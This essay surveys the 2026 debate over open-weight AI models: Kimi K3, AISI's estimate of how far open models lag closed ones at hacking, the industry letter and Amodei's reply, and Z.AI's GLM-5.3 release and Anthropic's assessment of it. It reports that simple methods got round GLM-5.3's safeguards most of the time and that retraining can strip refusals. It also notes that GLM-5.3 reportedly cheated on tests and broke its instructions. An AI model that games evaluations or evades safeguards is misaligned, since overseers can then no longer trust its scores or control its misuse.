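Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that one independent index ranked it second in the world and another third, though Moonshot said it still trailed the best closed models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model also outranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a widely used comparison of text answers and cost roughly 40% less.

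Within a week, officials were publicly threatening Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that officials had also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. After technology companies protested, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

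The accusation of distillation was important to the case for sanctions because it attributed Moonshot's progress to American work. But according to Uren, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. Ball's opinion deserves some weight because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Lambert also thought people overstated the effect of distillation.

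### How far behind the open models were

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had just published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimated that the leading open models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

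AISI used two kinds of test. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, which ranged in difficulty from the level of a technical novice to that of an expert with ten years' experience. It also asked models to break into simulated networks without help. The simulation it described in most detail was a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared release dates.

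| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated company network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

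The headline figure comes from GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, separately found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which supports the lower end of the range. AISI thought the simulated networks gave weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did little to maximize their performance.

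Attackers also care about price. A full run at the company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was worse at hacking, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for $85 and would need only one run to succeed.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the big improvements seen in April with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 was too new to be included in the study, but CAISI later found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

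### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Twenty-five companies and other organisations defended open models on 24 July in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to American policymakers. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and the list had grown to 77 by 28 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*.

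The signatories wrote that open weights let small organisations build on advanced AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that nobody can recall released weights and that people can modify them in ways that are hard to trace. But they thought openness might be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because many people could find weaknesses and because defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. They asked the government to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. They did not mention China, although Kimi K3 had prompted the campaign.

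Hugging Face's recent experience supported their point about defenders. When the company tried to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models that month, it had to submit real attack commands, and the safeguards on closed models blocked the work. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Uren reports that the model helped the company reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to another company. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, treats the incident as clear evidence that open models make defence easier.

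It is good evidence that safeguards can keep a defender from getting help in an emergency. A closed provider could fix much of the problem by approving security teams in advance for a less restricted model, as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to do. But a company that has not applied before an attack needs help the same day, and some companies will not want to send evidence of a break-in to any outside firm.

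Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger was the same whether or not that government published the weights, and that the worst model might be one China trained in secret for its army.

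His second fear was misuse. He thought open models might pose a higher risk than closed ones, wherever they came from, but that barring American businesses from using them would not help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three other measures:

- stopping sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and cracking down on smuggling;
- deterring distillation on an industrial scale;
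- testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for dangerous abilities before release.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He worried most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine could take years. Shevlane and Dafoe described this asymmetry in 2020. The signatories' comparison with open-source software does not address it, because programmers can patch software. Amodei did not claim to know whether wide access would favour defenders against every threat, and he wanted testing to settle the question.

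### Z.AI delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.AI's own results, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI also reported that GLM-5.3 trailed only those two, among the models it compared, on a test of building exploits.

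Z.AI acknowledged that such abilities help attackers as well as defenders, and let selected security partners test the model before it published the weights. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Wagner called the delay a sign of more sophisticated risk management in China. Concordia AI later wrote its framework on open weights with Z.AI, so Wagner was not an independent observer, but the delay was a real change.

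It also lasted only eleven days. Z.AI had promised to publish the weights within two weeks and did so on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Partners may be able to find some flaws in that time, but organisations usually need much longer to fix them and get customers to install the fixes. Z.AI had also committed to a deadline without publicly naming a test result that would make it withhold the weights.

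The company had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusals come with the downloaded weights, and users can remove them with further training.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best. OpenAI had signed the letter defending open weights three weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, since the letter opposed prohibition and did not promise that every model would be safe to open. But Brockman had become much more cautious since 2016, when he defended spreading AI widely.

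### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview to see whether the cyber capabilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April were now available to anyone. They also asked whether GLM-5.3's safeguards would keep criminals from using those capabilities, and compared them with the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models.

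Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. In simulated tests, simple methods got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased malicious people's ability to hack, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

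Other testers broadly agreed about the model's skill. On 17 September, CAISI had called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks but break its instructions in separate tests. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so the high scores should be checked for cheating.

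Lambert objected on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the six weeks since its release. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and a criminal who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. Six weeks is also a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and discovered.

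Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells competing closed models and chose what to test. The software writer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, acknowledged this commercial motive but thought Anthropic was right. jyn had already written that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were available to anyone, and that installing fixes across the industry would be harder than finding the flaws. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, also found the concerns credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

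Most of the lasting difference in risk compared with Claude comes from the decision to publish the weights. Fasano and colleagues blamed the added danger on lax safeguards, but OpenAI's gpt-oss tests suggest that stronger refusals would only have delayed unskilled attackers until somebody published a copy with the refusals removed.

### What a lag of a few months changes

Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights 20 weeks, or a little under five months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the two models are about equally good at building exploits, that lag is within AISI's range and shorter than the 6 to 12 months in which Anthropic had expected many other companies to catch up.

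Restricted access can therefore give defenders a useful head start, but only if they can finish repairs before an equally capable open model appears. Suppose they need six months to fix the flaws that a new closed model finds. If the open model appears ten months after the closed one, they finish four months early. If it appears after four months, attackers can use it for two months before the repairs are complete.

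The short lag is also relevant to Bostrom's worry about a close race, because a company that paused for six months for safety could lose its entire lead in hacking capability.

For supporters of open weights, a short lag strengthens the argument that holding back one model achieves little. Now that GLM-5.3 is part of the baseline of available models, an American company can release an equally capable model without adding much marginal risk. The first open model to reach a new level of ability can add more, because no earlier open model provides that ability. In hacking, those first models were now coming from China. A marginal-risk test that bound only American developers would therefore allow most of what they might want to release, while Chinese models kept raising the baseline.

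Saxe, a former Meta security researcher who co-founded a security company, concludes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that people should stop concentrating on denying attackers access to the best AI. He expects criminals to use adapted open models for fraud as well as hacking. In an interview in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, he adds that AI has so far favoured defenders, but that governments may train open models into powerful weapons. His advice suits flaws that people can repair. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, where defenders may need years to prepare and AISI's hacking measurements don't show how long the lag is.

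### Who stands to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to offer shares to the public. A ban on cheap Chinese competitors would help it, as Amodei admitted when he rejected one. The chip controls and action against distillation that he proposed instead would also help Anthropic, because they slow the same competitors. His proposed testing rule would apply to Anthropic's own models too, but a large company can afford tests more easily than a small one. He proposed exempting less capable models, which would spare most start-ups.

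Some of the reporting seems to conflict with his denial. Axios quoted an anonymous source close to the administration as saying that leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. According to The Decoder's summary, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national-security grounds. Neither account shows that Anthropic asked for a ban, because its stated policies also count as "restrictions" and Axios's source did not name a company.

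Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, including to organisations that run their own, and Amodei's first proposal would cut it off from customers in China. Microsoft and Google rent out computers on which customers can run open models, and many of the smaller signatories build products that become cheaper when the model is free. OpenAI and Google had a weaker commercial reason to sign because they also sell closed models. They may have wanted to avoid being isolated like Anthropic, but neither gave that as its reason. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money and market power.

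The Chinese developers also have commercial reasons for openness. Zixuan Li of Z.AI said in 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models", because the company needed acceptance abroad. Webster adds that a chip shortage makes it hard for these companies to serve customers while training new models. Publishing the weights lets others provide the computers that run the models.

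The Chinese government gains influence when foreigners build on Chinese technology, and free models undercut the high prices of American companies. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that described open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also ensuring "security and controllability". Reports in July suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open models, and Uren expected frequent releases of highly capable open models to end. A month later, Beijing nevertheless allowed Z.AI to publish GLM-5.3.

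Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban. The authorities already monitor the internet closely, and running a top model privately can require hardware worth millions of dollars. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible trigger.

Independent researchers have fewer products to protect, but many of them depend on open models for their work. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper arguing for limits on open weights, now says that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Her view is consistent with that paper, which objected only to openly releasing the most dangerous models.

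### What each measure can still affect

Since nobody can recall published weights, the proposals of 2026 act on other parts of the problem.

| Measure | What it can still affect | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by US companies | Which models law-abiding companies run | Criminals, foreign users and private copies |
| Duties on hosting services | People who rent computers to run a model | People with enough hardware, and foreign hosts |
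| Safer US open models | What honest users choose, and methods other developers can copy | Attackers who prefer a less protected model |
| Testing before release | Models that nobody has published yet | Developers outside the government's reach |
| Controls on chips and distillation | How soon the next models appear | Models already published |

A ban on use is the least effective of these against misuse, for the reason Amodei gave. It would also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2. The best argument for a ban is that Chinese models might behave badly or contain hidden weaknesses when American companies rely on them. The House committee warned that ordinary tests may miss such problems. It compared the models with network equipment from Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is imperfect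 because a company can run downloaded weights without the developer's help and usually replace a model more easily than a mobile network. But the committee found much of the use hard to track, and finding out where companies rely on these models is a sensible first step.

Duties on hosting services are more promising because the largest models are hard to run. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of 17 GPUs of the size that gpt-oss-120b fits on. Most people who want to use it have to rent computing power or pay a company that runs the model. A host can screen requests and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. The 2025 proposal went much further by requiring hosts to guarantee security. Few companies could honestly promise that, so the proposal would have worked much like a ban. A narrower duty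 to monitor for serious misuse would leave the models available, though attackers could still turn to foreign hosts or smaller models.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety. Federal agencies would also favour these models when they need to run AI on their own computers, and closed laboratories could sell developers the right to distil their models. This would give honest users an alternative to Chinese models, though an attacker would choose another model. The House committee said the United States still lacked such an alternative at a competitive price and performance. The larger benefit would come if American researchers found safeguards that survive retraining and Chinese developers adopted them.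 MIT Technology Review reported in October that, according to a recent paper, no current method withstands every attempt at tampering.

Testing before release is well timed because the developer can still decide not to publish. Under the proposal in the first Just Security article, any model, Chinese or American, could enter the US market only if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. A Chinese company that wants American customers would have a reason to cooperate, but if it published the weights without permission, they would still be available worldwide. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hoped that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons because it would also suffer from a pandemic.

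At the end of the year, the US government pursued chip controls more actively than any other measure. By mid-October it had not put the Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List, as Zhou notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November the Commerce Department temporarily limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, which they had been using through computers outside China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США ограничат удаленный доступ Китая к ИИ-чипам* (2026). Anthropic had also made distillation harder in October, for example by stopping users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning.

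These steps may already be delaying new models. Z.AI had planned GLM-5.5 for November but may not release it until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

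AISI compared release dates, so its figures measure how far behind an open model is when it is released. If Moonshot were the only open developer and each of its models started five months behind, the gap would grow to 11 months just before the next release with six months between releases, and to 17 months with a year between them. Models from other developers would narrow the gap somewhat, but slower releases would probably still give defenders a longer head start.

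Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, such as chips. But a company that cannot get enough chips to serve its own customers has even more reason to publish its model's weights and let others run it. The United States can delay or weaken the next Chinese model, but only the developer or the Chinese government can decide to keep it closed.
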